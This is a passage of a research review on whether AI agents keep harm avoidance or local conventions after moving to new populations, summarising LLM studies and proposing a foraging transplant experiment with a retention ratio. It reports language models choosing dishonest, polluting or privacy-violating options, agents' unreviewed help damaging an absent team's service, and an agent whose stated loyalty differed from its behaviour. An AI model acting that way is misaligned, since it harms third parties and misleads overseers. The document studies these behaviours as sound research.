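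The first two columns show how often each model cooperated, or how much it contributed. The last column shows how much the opponent mattered in predicting a model's score from the experimental conditions. The values for all the conditions add up to 100.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories | Weight of the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 20.1% | 68.1% | 15.3 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 34.0% | 55.8% | 36.9 |
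| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 19.9% | 48.7% | 9.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.7% | 15.3% | 22.2 |

The nine models' scores in the moral stories ranged from 7.9 to 76.3 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the opponent's behaviour mattered more than the type of game, the story or the risk of going out of business. The conditions explained only about a quarter of the variation in Llama's behaviour. Its low figure doesn't mean that it stuck to its principles, because its behaviour was mostly unpredictable.

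Misreporting earnings hurt the other player, while the offences in the other two stories hurt users or the environment. Most models behaved best in the earnings story and worst in the privacy story. They may have given less weight to people outside the game, but the difference could also be because the players were partners in the earnings story and competitors in the other two.

In the pollution story, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a polluting competitor's example especially closely. Retaliation alone can't explain this, because polluting also harms the environment, which had done nothing to the model. The model may have been protecting itself against a competitor with lower costs, or it may have taken the competitor's conduct as a sign of what was normal. Opponents in MoralSim acted badly but didn't praise or punish anyone, so the results only show how models respond to others' behavior, not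 to their approval or disapproval. Each run also began with the opponent already in place, so no model moved from one population to another. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Favouring one's own group

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave language models a much richer record of what others do. Eight agents belonged to two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent kept a log of what it gave and received, and of everyone's group. Afterwards, each agent made separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus those it gave to the member of the other. The study covered 15 OpenAI models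 and about 4,400 of these eight-agent societies, with a smaller set of tests on three Claude models.

Group names alone had a large effect only when models couldn't keep any points themselves. Without any shared history, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 9.57 points in that case, but by 2.25 when it could keep points. The ten rounds of shared history then added another 7.75 points. Thirteen of the 15 OpenAI models showed some effect of history, and these also favoured strangers who had their group's name.

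To find out what the agents were taking from this history, Chen replaced it with invented records. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other. A fourth record again had each group favouring itself, but the particular candidate from the agent's group had always been stingy to the agent, and the candidate from the other group had been generous. Positive numbers mean that the agent favoured its own group:

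| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 5.97 | 1.15 | –5.04 | 4.31 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 8.96 | 0.24 | –9.01 | –8.85 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.61 | 0.02 | –6.72 | –7.51 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 5.74 | 0.03 | –5.91 | –4.80 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.83 | 0.00 | –3.23 | –4.02 |

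Favouritism nearly disappeared when agents had seen even splits, and it reversed in every model when their own group had favoured the other group. Eleven of the OpenAI models also sided with a generous outsider over a stingy insider, while the four smallest sided with the insider. Chen concludes that these agents have no fixed loyalty and copy what they have seen their group do.

GPT-6 Astra is the most relevant case for transplant tests. In the live games it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so an observer would have called it fair. But every copy began with an even split, so each one saw only even splits. When Astra read a record of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group too. It did this when the record contained only other agents' choices (4.96 points), but hardly at all when the record contained only Astra's own choices (0.23). A population of foragers could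 likewise be peaceful because its members have seen only peaceful behaviour, and nobody would find out until one of them was moved into a violent population.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best candidate for an agent that resists the influence of the agents around it. It barely favoured its own group even when all the others favoured theirs. But it did favour the other group after seeing its own group do so, which is just as unequal, so it seems reluctant to favour its own side rather than opposed to unfairness in general. That result comes from eight societies.

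Chen also simulated moving agents between groups. After the ten rounds, an agent read a continuation of its own history in which it joined a different group, then divided points between two strangers, one from its old group and one from its new group. Fourteen of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the new group, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so by 9.8 points out of 10. Terra also turned against old companions who had been good to it, while five models, including GPT-6 Astra, kept rewarding theirs. Yet Terra still mostly said it belonged with its old group, so an interview would have given the wrong idea of how it behaved.

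This move changed whom the agent favoured, but all the groups had formed in the same way, so the agent didn't have to choose between its old group's practice and a different one. Moving an agent from a group that splits evenly into one that favours its own members would be closer to a transplant.

The invented records show allocations without any praise or blame, so Chen's agents picked up a practice that nobody enforced, much as some newcomers copy their hosts' unenforced quirks. Approval did matter in another of Chen's experiments, where an agent could give up a point to disavow a group member caught cheating. Nearly all models usually did so. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the rate fell to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, 42 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for o3. So a newcomer might still avoid doing harm but stop objecting to it when its hosts don't mind.

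The size of these effects depends on the wording of the prompt. For some smaller and mid-sized models, rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the effect of history.

### Whether an unfair division is a harm

Suppose an agent gives ten points to a member of its own group and none to an outsider. The outsider has five fewer points than an even split would give, but no fewer than before the decision. The agent has harmed the outsider if harm means getting less than a fair share, but not if it means ending up worse off than before. Researchers in Turiel's tradition would probably treat the case as moral under either definition, since they count injustice as a moral matter as well as injury.

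Measuring harm by the hosts' losses after a transplant requires the narrower meaning of harm avoidance, so the favouritism results are only indirect evidence. Chen's measure can also miss selfishness, because an agent that keeps all ten points scores zero for favouritism, the same as one that gives five to each candidate.

A small change would make the experiment test harm instead of unfair division. The experimenter could give both candidates 5 points at the start and let the agent move points from one to the other. The final holdings could be the same as before, but one candidate would have lost points. An agent that copied its group's favouritism when dividing points but refused to when moving them would be distinguishing between withholding a benefit and taking something away.

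### Harm to a team that isn't there

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measured actual damage. Two agents built on the same model worked on shared software, each with its own task and no reward for helping the other. Sometimes one needed a change to a file that the other controlled. In half of these tasks, the obvious change broke an absent team's service, although a safe alternative always existed. A reviewer normally checked such changes, but the researchers studied what happened when no reviewer was available.

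The table shows how often an agent's help damaged the absent team's service in these risky tasks. Before the main tasks, the agents worked through two other tasks with the reviewer present. In one condition these earlier tasks were harmless, and in the other the obvious change was harmful and the reviewer would reject it.

| Model | After harmless practice tasks | After risky practice tasks |
|---|---|---|
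| **GPT-6 Luna** | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Experience with risky changes under review made three of the models' later help safer, even though the reviewer had gone. In that respect they resemble an agent that keeps a habit after leaving the population that taught it. But the harmful changes probably came from carelessness rather than a willingness to cause harm. Nobody told the agents about the absent team's losses, and the tests they could run still passed after a harmful change. When the researchers told GPT-6 Luna about earlier damage, the harmful share of its help fell from 43.9 to 25.5 per cent, and to 20.7 per cent when they named the exact cause. It also helped more often than before. Similarly, if a forager had never learned what its beam does to others, its shooting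 would be little evidence of whether it was willing to cause harm.

Seeing a partner's messages mainly affected how often agents helped. With a shared message channel, GPT-6 Luna helped in 86 per cent of tasks, and 44.7 per cent of its help in risky tasks did damage. Without the channel, it helped in 20 per cent of tasks, and 33.3 per cent of its help in risky tasks did damage. The 33.3 per cent figure probably rests on only about 20 cases, so the agents may have been equally careless in both conditions. But if help was equally common in risky and safe tasks, about 38 per cent of risky tasks ended in harm with the channel, compared with about 7 per cent without it. A newcomer could therefore do more harm in a population that shares messages because it has more chances to help.

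### What the hosts believe and what they say

Most of these experiments change how others behave. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, instead changed what people in the wider community believed was good. They gave three language models a one-off game called Snowdrift, in which two people each gain 3 dollars if at least one of them does a job. The job costs 1.50 dollars, and they share the cost if both do it. If the other person does the job with probability $p$, a player can expect

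$$1.5 + 0.75p \;\text{ from doing it,} \qquad 3p \;\text{ from leaving it to the other.}$$

The two are equal at $p = 2/3$. When $p$ is higher, a purely selfish player leaves the job to the other player, who then has to pay for it alone.

When the prompt only mentioned the community's beliefs, the models generally cooperated less as more of the community approved of cooperating. They seem to have treated approval as a sign that the other person would do the job. When the prompt also described the user as caring about money, conforming and acting on the beliefs they expressed, the models generally cooperated more as approval rose. Whether a newcomer exploits a cooperative community or imitates it may therefore depend on a few sentences in its prompt.

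The same arithmetic can make a selfish newcomer look principled. In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, which has a similar structure, a visitor among hawks does best by playing dove, so it would stay peaceful out of self-interest. A test that moves an agent into a violent population therefore needs payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent gains by causing harm whatever the hosts do.

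Authority is another part of Turiel's test. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 agents discussed policies such as a return to the office five days a week. The researcher told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy. Between 64 and 94 per cent of these agents, depending on the model, failed to oppose it in public. It made no significant difference whether the policy came from the top or had only weak support from peers.

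This is closer to the opposite of Turiel's independence from authority, because these agents went along with the policy whoever backed it. The study also provides little evidence about harm, because its scenarios avoided policies with a clearly wrong side. The prompt gave the agents their beliefs, a wish to fit in, and reason to think that few others agreed with them. Without the wish to fit in and the false impression of consensus, conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 per cent. A program scored the statements by looking for words such as "oppose" and "reasonable", and counted neutral statements as conformity. Its scores matched those of human judges 82 per cent of the time.

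In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) first had each model judge moral dilemmas on its own, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, using a seven-point scale. Each model then heard arguments from three copies of itself that the researchers had told to take particular positions. The more capable models held out against a majority but gave way when all three copies disagreed with them. A forager that moves alone always faces hosts who agree with one another. If it starts firing, the experimenter could repeat the move with one host that never fires, to test whether one ally is enough to keep the forager from firing.

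In a separate experiment, the models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards an opposing view near their own, but only 7 to 24 per cent towards a distant one. If behaviour shifts in the same way, a peaceful agent might resist a very violent population but lose its restraint through a series of moves to slightly more violent ones. The evidence for this is thin because Wang and Koch measured stated judgements about dilemmas that have no agreed answer, and the models gained nothing by changing position.

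### Why the separate results can't be combined

No published study appears to have tested both harm avoidance and an arbitrary convention in the same agents after moving them to a new population. Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms therefore hasn't been tested by comparing these two kinds of habit, which is the test that matters most here.

Two sets of results might together suggest that GPT-4o gives up arbitrary preferences under social pressure but keeps its restraint, although this inference combines different studies. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that other participants preferred the other. Four of the six models, including GPT-4o, followed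 the others more often when everyone could see their vote than when it was secret. In MoralSim, GPT-4o chose the moral option about two thirds of the time.

The two experiments differ in too many other ways. One sentence in the prompt created the preference for apples, while GPT-4o's restraint presumably came from its training. An agent loses nothing by switching fruit, but it gains by switching to dishonesty or pollution. The voters stated a preference, whereas MoralSim's opponents acted. The main voting test also included four other opinions, while MoralSim had a single opponent.

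That last difference alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose an agent treats harm and custom alike, and its odds of switching to what others do start at 1 to 8 and double with each person it sees doing it. With four others, the odds are 2 to 1, so it switches 67 per cent of the time. With one opponent, they are 1 to 4, so it switches 20 per cent of the time. An observer who combined the two results would wrongly conclude that the agent distinguishes harm from custom.

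Even under more closely matched conditions, separate experiments can't establish how many newcomers would both give up a convention and keep their restraint. If 60 per cent of newcomers in one experiment give up the convention, and 60 per cent of similar newcomers in another keep their restraint, the share that would do both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. To find out, an experimenter has to observe both habits in each newcomer.

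## How to measure the contrast between harm avoidance and convention

To observe both habits in each newcomer, an experimenter needs a world with an act that injures others, an arbitrary rule, and a way to punish anyone who commits the act or breaks the rule. The foraging world of Köster and colleagues already has most of this, with a poisonous berry, a harmless berry that can be taboo, and a beam for punishing. A full design based on that world has been proposed but not run, and the rates in its worked examples are invented.

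### What the foraging experiment found

The published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), covers 35 populations of twelve foragers. In each episode, eight of the twelve spent 1,000 steps in a world with 24 kinds of berry. Five populations had no taboos. In fifteen, only the poisonous berry was taboo. In the other fifteen, one harmless berry was taboo as well.

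Foragers without taboos never learned to avoid the poison, while those with one taboo did and those with two avoided it more reliably. Late in training, foragers with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries than those with one, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. After the early stages, populations with either set of rules earned more than those with none, even after subtracting their losses from punishment. Adding the harmless taboo raised earnings further for a while, but the advantage was statistically significant only in the fourth and fifth of ten training periods.

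Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to practice. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives foragers more chances to learn it. Foragers have to learn to comply with each rule separately, and they learn faster once punishment is reliable. Among populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of –0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (–0.39) and could have been due to chance.

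The researchers also tested foragers alone. They took copies from 20 points in training, froze their networks, and put each copy in a room containing only one berry or one marked forager. They timed how long the copy took to eat the berry or fire at the forager, up to 30 steps. Foragers avoided the berries that had been taboo in their population even though nobody was there to punish them. An experimenter could use the same test to measure how strong each of a newcomer's habits is before moving it.

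### An act that injures someone else

The poison taboo is a prudential rule and protects only the forager that follows it. Eating the poison doesn't leave the others short of food, because berries grow back quickly.

The beam is a poor choice for the harmful act, even though it injures others, because foragers also punish with it and lose points if they fire it at an unmarked forager.

A two-player game called Coins has a better candidate. It is one of nine simulated worlds that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide in *SocialJax*. Each coin has one player's colour. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Suppose an agent's training reward counts each point of the other player's as $w$ of its own. Taking the other's coin is then worth

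$$1 - 2w,$$

which is positive until $w$ reaches one half. The training results fit this. Agents averaged a return of 39 with $w = 0$ and 93 with $w = 0.25$, but 162 with $w = 0.5$, almost as much as the 164 they averaged when both players shared all rewards equally.

Some harms in existing environments lack this structure. In the mushroom game from Agapiou and colleagues' Melting Pot 2.0, eating an orange mushroom can destroy red ones that others might have eaten. But the eater also loses 0.1 points, so a selfish agent has a reason to avoid orange mushrooms.

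The rule from Coins is easy to add to the foraging world. The experimenter removes the poison and puts rings on some berries, each in the colour of the forager that owns it. A forager that eats a ringed berry gets the usual 4 points, but if it isn't the owner, the owner loses 8 points and flashes so the eater can learn about the loss.

In the home population, eating a red berry or someone else's ringed berry marks the eater, and marked foragers get shot. Home foragers therefore learn to avoid both. The host population has learned to prefer red berries to blue ones and to take any ringed berry within easy reach.

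### The retention ratio

The experimenter records how often home foragers, hosts and the newcomer do the same thing when they have the chance. The retention ratio then gives the newcomer's position between the other two:

$$R = \frac{\text{host rate} - \text{newcomer rate}}{\text{host rate} - \text{home rate}}$$

A newcomer that behaves just as it did at home has an $R$ of 1, and one that behaves like its hosts has an $R$ of 0. The contrast is the difference between the two habits:

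$$C = R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{convention}}$$

Suppose the experimenter finds these rates:

| | Home | Hosts | Newcomer | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes another forager's ringed berry** | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| **Picks blue over red** | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

For the ringed berries, the newcomer is 0.30 below its hosts, which is 0.86 of the 0.35 gap. For the colours, it is 0.15 above them, which is 0.17 of the 0.90 gap. This newcomer has therefore kept most of its restraint and given up most of its colour preference, and the contrast, the difference between the two fractions, is 0.69.

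A ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the newcomer took 50 per cent of the ringed berries, more than its hosts do, $R$ would be –0.29. If it took only 2 per cent, fewer than at home, $R$ would be 1.09. Researchers should always report both ratios with the contrast, because the contrast is zero whether a newcomer fully keeps both norms or fully abandons both.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured a different kind of transplant on a similar scale. They gave the memories of an LLM agent with a strongly authoritarian personality to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personality descriptions. On a set of behavioural tests, ordinary agents averaged 0.19, the authoritarian agent 0.90 and the recipients 0.60. The recipients had moved 59 per cent of the way from the ordinary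 average to the authoritarian agent's score, which is a retention of 0.41. The agents around them hadn't changed, so the figure measures only how much of their behaviour depended on memory.

The size of the contrast depends on the scale of measurement. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent is a small part of a rise from 5 to 40 per cent, but it also doubles the rate at which the newcomer takes ringed berries. Statisticians often compare rates by their log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1. On that scale, the ratios in the example are 0.71 and 0.26, and the contrast falls from 0.69 to 0.44.

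In a closer case, changing the scale could reverse the sign of the contrast. The experimenter can prevent this by training hosts that take ringed berries at 95 per cent of opportunities. Home foragers would then follow each of their two rules 95 per cent of the time, and hosts would follow each of them 5 per cent of the time. Whichever rule the newcomer followed more often would have the higher ratio on any sensible scale.

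### Which hosts the ratio requires

If the hosts also took ringed berries only 5 per cent of the time, the denominator would be zero and $R$ would be undefined. A very small gap between hosts and home foragers is nearly as bad, because a few berries might change $R$ substantially. With hosts at 10 per cent, a newcomer at 7 per cent would have an $R$ of 0.6 and one at 12 per cent an $R$ of –0.4. A test of harm avoidance therefore needs hosts that harm one another much more than home foragers do.

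Such hosts may tolerate harm, taking ringed berries themselves and ignoring what the newcomer does, or they may enforce it by shooting a forager that leaves a ringed berry uneaten. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms. The conjecture applies only to enforcing hosts, because tolerant hosts impose no sanctions and so have no norm in favour of taking ringed berries. If it is right and the enforcing hosts also enforce their colour preference, both ratios should fall towards zero.

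Peaceful hosts are still useful as a comparison. With two colours and two ways of treating ringed berries, there are four kinds of host:

| | Hosts take ringed berries | Hosts leave them |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosts prefer red** | Both home habits clash with local practice | Only the colour preference clashes |
| **Hosts prefer blue, as at home** | Only the restraint clashes | Nothing clashes, but the hosts are strangers |

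Only the first of these gives both ratios, and the others help to explain them. If the newcomer takes many more ringed berries among hosts that take them and eat red than among hosts that take them and eat blue, the clash over colours has probably contributed to its loss of restraint. If its behaviour changes even among hosts that leave ringed berries and prefer blue, meeting strangers itself has an effect. The experimenter needs to train only two of the four populations, one that takes ringed berries and one that leaves them, and can make the other two by swapping red and blue in everything the hosts see.

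### Counting what others lose

So far, the harm measure counts one kind of act, chosen in advance. The traffic game of Lerer and Peysakhovich shows why this is risky. An experimenter who studied only a population that drives on the left might list keeping left as a way to avoid harm. A newcomer that kept left among hosts who drive on the right would then have a harm retention of 1, even though it collided with them.

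Lerer and Peysakhovich reported the newcomer's own score, which doesn't show what happened to the other drivers. A low score could come from collisions, from driving into walls, or from reaching few goals. The harm measure should therefore start from the hosts' losses. As with Melting Pot's background populations, those losses mean little without a second run in which a resident takes the newcomer's place. Both runs should start from the same saved state, and the difference between them is the harm that the newcomer adds:

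$$D = L_{\text{newcomer}} - L_{\text{resident}}$$

$L$ is the total that everyone else loses. If nine drivers that keep right lose a total of 10 points per episode when the tenth driver is a resident, and 60 when it is a newcomer that keeps left, the newcomer adds 50 points of harm. The comparison needs a resident as the tenth driver because traffic with only nine cars would have fewer collisions whoever was missing.

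Alisch and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their LLM agents. They saved the final state of one simulated world and continued it three times for 24 hours, once unchanged and twice with one agent carrying another's memories and conversation history. The other agents started from the same state each time.

The same calculation works for the foragers. Let each agent have 50 chances per episode to take a ringed berry. A resident takes 20 and causes 160 points of losses. The newcomer takes 5 and causes 40, so $D$ is –120, and the hosts are better off with the newcomer than with one of their own. At its home rate the newcomer would have caused 20 points of losses on average, so the ratio based on losses is

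$$\frac{160 - 40}{160 - 20} \approx 0.86,$$

the same as before. If it had come out much lower than the ratio based on berries taken, the newcomer would be hurting its hosts in some way the experimenter hadn't listed, such as blocking their path.

The traffic game fails as a test even if the experimenter measures losses, because a driver that cared about the others would change sides as soon as it understood the local rule. It would give up its convention to avoid harm, so a low $R_{\text{convention}}$ would be evidence of harm avoidance, which the experimenter is trying to separate from convention. The convention in a transplant has to be one that the newcomer can keep or drop without affecting anyone else. The experimenter can check this beforehand by putting two scripted agents among the hosts, one that eats only red and one that eats only blue, and comparing the hosts' losses.

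Guo and colleagues also considered returns alone insufficient, so they added a measure of cooperation to each of their worlds. In Coins, they count how many coins of its own colour a player collects. This count depends on both restraint and skill. A player that takes 30 of its own coins and 30 of its partner's would seem more cooperative than one that takes 10 of its own and none of its partner's, even though the first player made its partner lose 60 points.

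### Making the two rules equal

A contrast of 0.69 means little if one rule was easier to keep than the other. The experimenter can arrange the berries so that both rules are equally hard to keep. In a colour trial, a red berry is next to the forager and a blue one is five steps further away. In a harm trial, the near berry has another forager's ring and the far one has no ring. In both trials, keeping the home rule takes five extra steps and leads to a berry worth 4 points.

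Only trials in which the agent picks one of the two berries should count. In the study by Alisch and colleagues, one recipient did nothing for 24 hours because it had inherited the state of an agent that had already gone silent. If every trial counted, such an agent would appear to avoid harm perfectly, because it never picks a berry.

The newcomer should also see its hosts break each home rule equally often. In Köster and colleagues' world, a forager sees a window of 15 by 15 squares, so the program can record every time a host eats a red berry or takes a ringed one within view. If the newcomer sees hosts eat red berries ten times as often as it sees them take ringed ones, it has more evidence about colours than about rings. Some habits are also easier to notice than others. In Li and colleagues' café simulation, a regular but irrelevant pause in the hosts' movements led a model to the wrong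 rule.

Equal punishment at home is harder to arrange, because how often a forager is punished for each offence depends on how often it commits that offence. It is simpler to check, before the move, whether each newcomer avoids both kinds of berry about equally. The experimenter can put a frozen copy of the newcomer in the empty room, first with a red berry and then with a ringed one. If the copy avoids one much more than the other, the home population needs further training. Rings should also be as easy as colours for an untrained forager to recognise.

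A stronger control uses a second set of home and host populations, identical to the first except that when someone takes a ringed berry, the owner flashes but loses nothing. The ban on ringed berries is then a silly rule, enforced in the same way as the original ban. If newcomers from the original populations have an $R$ of 0.86 for ringed berries and those from the harmless version have 0.80, almost all of the apparent restraint comes from something other than the owner's loss.

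The experimenter should also try the measure on agents whose motives are known. Foragers trained only on their own rewards have the same incentives under both rules, so their contrast should be close to zero. If it isn't, the rules differ in some way the experimenter has overlooked. Foragers whose reward counts the owner's loss in full, both before and after the move, should soon pick the nearer berry whatever its colour but still leave ringed ones, so their contrast should be close to 1. If the test can't distinguish these two kinds of forager, it can't reveal anything about foragers whose motives are unknown.

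### Separating sanctions from company

Köster and colleagues' foragers learn to shoot anyone who is marked, and the program decides which acts lead to a mark. The experimenter could therefore change what the hosts punish without retraining or replacing them. The same hosts could enforce a ban on taking ringed berries, a duty to take them, or no rule. The experimenter should vary the punishments for colours in the same way, so that the two rules stay equal.

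The change in $R$ between these runs is a simple version of the measure of intrinsic motivation in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*. If the newcomer's harm retention is 0.86 without sanctions and 0.80 when the hosts shoot anyone who leaves a ringed berry, punishment has little influence on its restraint. If retention drops to 0.30 under the same sanctions, the newcomer's restraint depended mostly on not being punished for it.

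The newcomer should also be compared with foragers that stay at home, because behaviour there can change if learning continues. In the preprint of their study, Köster and colleagues describe populations that had learned to shoot only marked foragers and later went back to shooting unmarked ones as well. This happened only in populations with a single taboo. A newcomer from such a population might have started shooting unmarked foragers even if it had not moved. The home rate in the formula should therefore come from foragers that stayed behind and kept learning for as long as the newcomer did.

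The relapses are also a reason to give home and host populations the same number of taboos. In the preprint, the effect of a harmless taboo on earnings varied with the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison acted. The experimenter should also match the numbers of players and berry types, but there is no delay to match once the poison is gone.

The experimenter should keep some foragers at home and switch off the punishments there. If these foragers start taking ringed berries as fast as the newcomers do, the newcomers probably changed because nobody punished them any more, and the hosts' example had little effect.

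Finally, the newcomer should be returned to its home population. Suppose it has adopted both of its hosts' habits. If it avoids ringed berries as soon as it returns, before any agent has shot it, it had retained its old habit and was responding to the agents around it. If it has to be shot many times first, training among the hosts had overwritten the old habit. Moving a forager from the host population to the same home for the first time shows how long the rule takes to learn from scratch. If the newcomer relearns the rule faster than this, it has retained something that its behaviour among the hosts didn't show.

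### Change over time

The contrast depends on when the experimenter measures it. Immediately after the move, the newcomer has learned nothing about its hosts and both ratios are likely to be near 1. Much later, both may be near 0. Suppose that the colour preference loses half its remaining strength every 500 episodes and the restraint every 2,000:

| Episodes after the move | $R_{\text{harm}}$ | $R_{\text{convention}}$ | Contrast |
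|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **1,000** | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| **10,000** | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

This newcomer gives up both harm avoidance and the convention, but harm avoidance more slowly, so an experimenter who measured only after 1,000 episodes would wrongly conclude that harm avoidance is more general. A newcomer whose restraint levelled off at 0.7 would look the same after 1,000 episodes but different after 10,000. The experimenter should therefore plot both ratios over time until they stop changing, or at least report that they were still falling when the run ended.

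In Köster and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of the harmless taboo was present in the middle of training but gone by the end, so a single measurement could have shown either a benefit or none. The experimenter should decide before the move when to calculate the contrast, to avoid choosing a time that favors a particular result.

To help interpret the curves, the experimenter can save frozen copies of the newcomer's network at regular intervals and test each one in the empty room. If the newcomer takes ringed berries among its hosts but still avoids them in the room, it has learned to behave differently in company. It has changed more thoroughly if it takes them in the room too.

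### Counting populations instead of agents

Köster and colleagues trained 180 foragers with one taboo and 180 with two, in populations of twelve. Their statistical tests compare 15 populations with 15 rather than individual foragers. Foragers that learn together influence one another, so the members of a peaceful population are not independent evidence that such training produces peaceful agents.

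The same applies to newcomers. Suppose that the contrast varies between home populations with a standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and between newcomers from the same population with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$. With $k$ populations and $m$ newcomers from each, the standard error of the average contrast is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}}$$

If both standard deviations are 0.2, 50 newcomers from each of two populations give a standard error of 0.14, while five from each of twenty populations give 0.05 with the same total of 100 newcomers. Moving more agents from the same two populations would barely help, because the first term would stay the same.

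In a transplant, each home population should also have its own host population. If all twenty home populations send their newcomers to the same hosts, the result may depend on something peculiar to those hosts. Alisch and colleagues have a similar problem with their donor. They averaged the repeated measurements for each pair of donor and recipient and treated the pair as one observation, but the same authoritarian agent was the donor in all twenty pairs. They acknowledge that they didn't test how much the result depends on the donor.

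The experimenter can then calculate one contrast for each pair of populations. Every newcomer should enter a separate copy of the host population, so that newcomers don't influence one another, and each should face both kinds of trial. Some pairs will have too small a gap between home and host rates for a useful ratio. Before looking at any newcomer's behaviour, the experimenter should set a minimum gap, such as 0.3, and exclude the pairs that fall below it.

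Training forty populations takes a lot of computing, but less than it used to. Guo and colleagues report that training in their worlds is at least 50 times as fast as in Melting Pot 2.0 on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics chip. Their fastest method is unsuitable here because all agents in a population share one network, so every newcomer from that population would be a copy of the same agent. They also provide a slower version with separate networks.

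Even forty populations of LLM agents may provide less evidence than their number suggests. Alisch and colleagues ran one world of fifty agents ten times from the same starting point, and 23 pairs of agents formed lasting contacts in at least four runs, compared with about 12 expected by chance given how sociable each agent was. The model and the starting personalities therefore partly determine what happens in such a world, though the researchers found no such surplus of recurring pairs with other models or other sets of personalities. An experimenter can use populations built from one model to measure how reliably that model's agents keep their restraint, but needs populations built from other models to test whether the result holds more widely.

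## What a positive result would and would not show

Suppose that the experiment succeeds. In pair after pair of populations, newcomers soon eat red berries as their hosts do, but they keep leaving berries that carry another forager's ring, although the hosts take them freely. This result invites an argument in three steps:

1. The newcomers' restraint is general, since it holds among agents that don't share it.
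2. It is general because the newcomers track harm to others.
3. Tracking harm to others is a large part of having a moral concept.

If all three are true, and the newcomers learned their restraint by interacting with other agents, then agents can learn part of morality from interaction alone. But the same behaviour could arise in several other ways, most of which have little to do with harm.

### Restraint that pays everywhere

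A habit can survive a move because the same payoffs apply everywhere. Suppose foragers in every population shoot anyone who robs them but ignore thefts from others. A hit takes 35 points from the thief. In the harm trials, a plain berry lies five steps beyond the ringed one. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a forager that walks on to the plain berry loses only about 0.2 points. Stealing then gains a forager points on average only if owners shoot and hit the thief less than about 0.6 per cent of the time. A newcomer would leave ringed berries alone in every population out of self-interest, just as it would avoid poison.

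An experimenter can test this by changing what theft earns the thief while keeping the owner's loss at 8 points. For example, they could remove the owners' beams and make the newcomer steal a few times, so it learns that nobody hits back. If it then keeps stealing, its restraint was general only across populations that defend their property.

### Rigid habits

A newcomer that has changed its diet has shown some flexibility, but it may still be rigid about rings. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem when they measured helping in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. In their world, a tall agent can reach fruit on trees and a short one can't. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, but all fruit looks the same to the tall one. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short agent has tried and failed to get, then dropping it for the short agent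 to eat. The researchers put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, so that a helper spent more time walking and less time eating.

As the cost of helping rose, agents whose reward took the other's welfare into account helped more steadily than more selfish agents. Mao and colleagues point out that steady helping isn't enough to call an agent's behaviour more moral, because the agent may be insensitive to costs of any kind. They would also require it to respond to costs in a morally neutral task. So far, their agents had differed only in how they helped.

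The same method suits the ringed berries. Let the newcomer count each point the owner loses as $w$ of its own, and put the plain berry $d$ steps further away than the ringed one. Considering only the next berry, the newcomer does better to steal when

$$4 - 8w > 4 \times 0.99^{d}$$

A newcomer that gives the owner's loss a weight of $w = 0.1$ should steal once the plain berry is more than 22 steps further away, while one with $w = 0.2$ should steal only beyond 50 steps. The distance at which a newcomer starts to steal therefore measures $w$.

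A newcomer that never steals may give the owner's loss a weight of at least one half, or it may have a fixed habit. To tell which, the experimenter can remove some owners from the map, leave their ringed berries, and make the newcomer eat a few so it learns that nobody loses anything. If it still walks 50 steps to avoid such a berry, it isn't doing so for the owner's sake.

### Restraint that the designer supplied

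Even if a newcomer responds to the owners' losses, it may not have learned this from other agents. Its designer may have built the concern into its reward, as with Melting Pot's prosocial agents. An experimenter can check by retraining the home population without that part of the reward. If the new foragers steal, the restraint came from the reward the designer chose.

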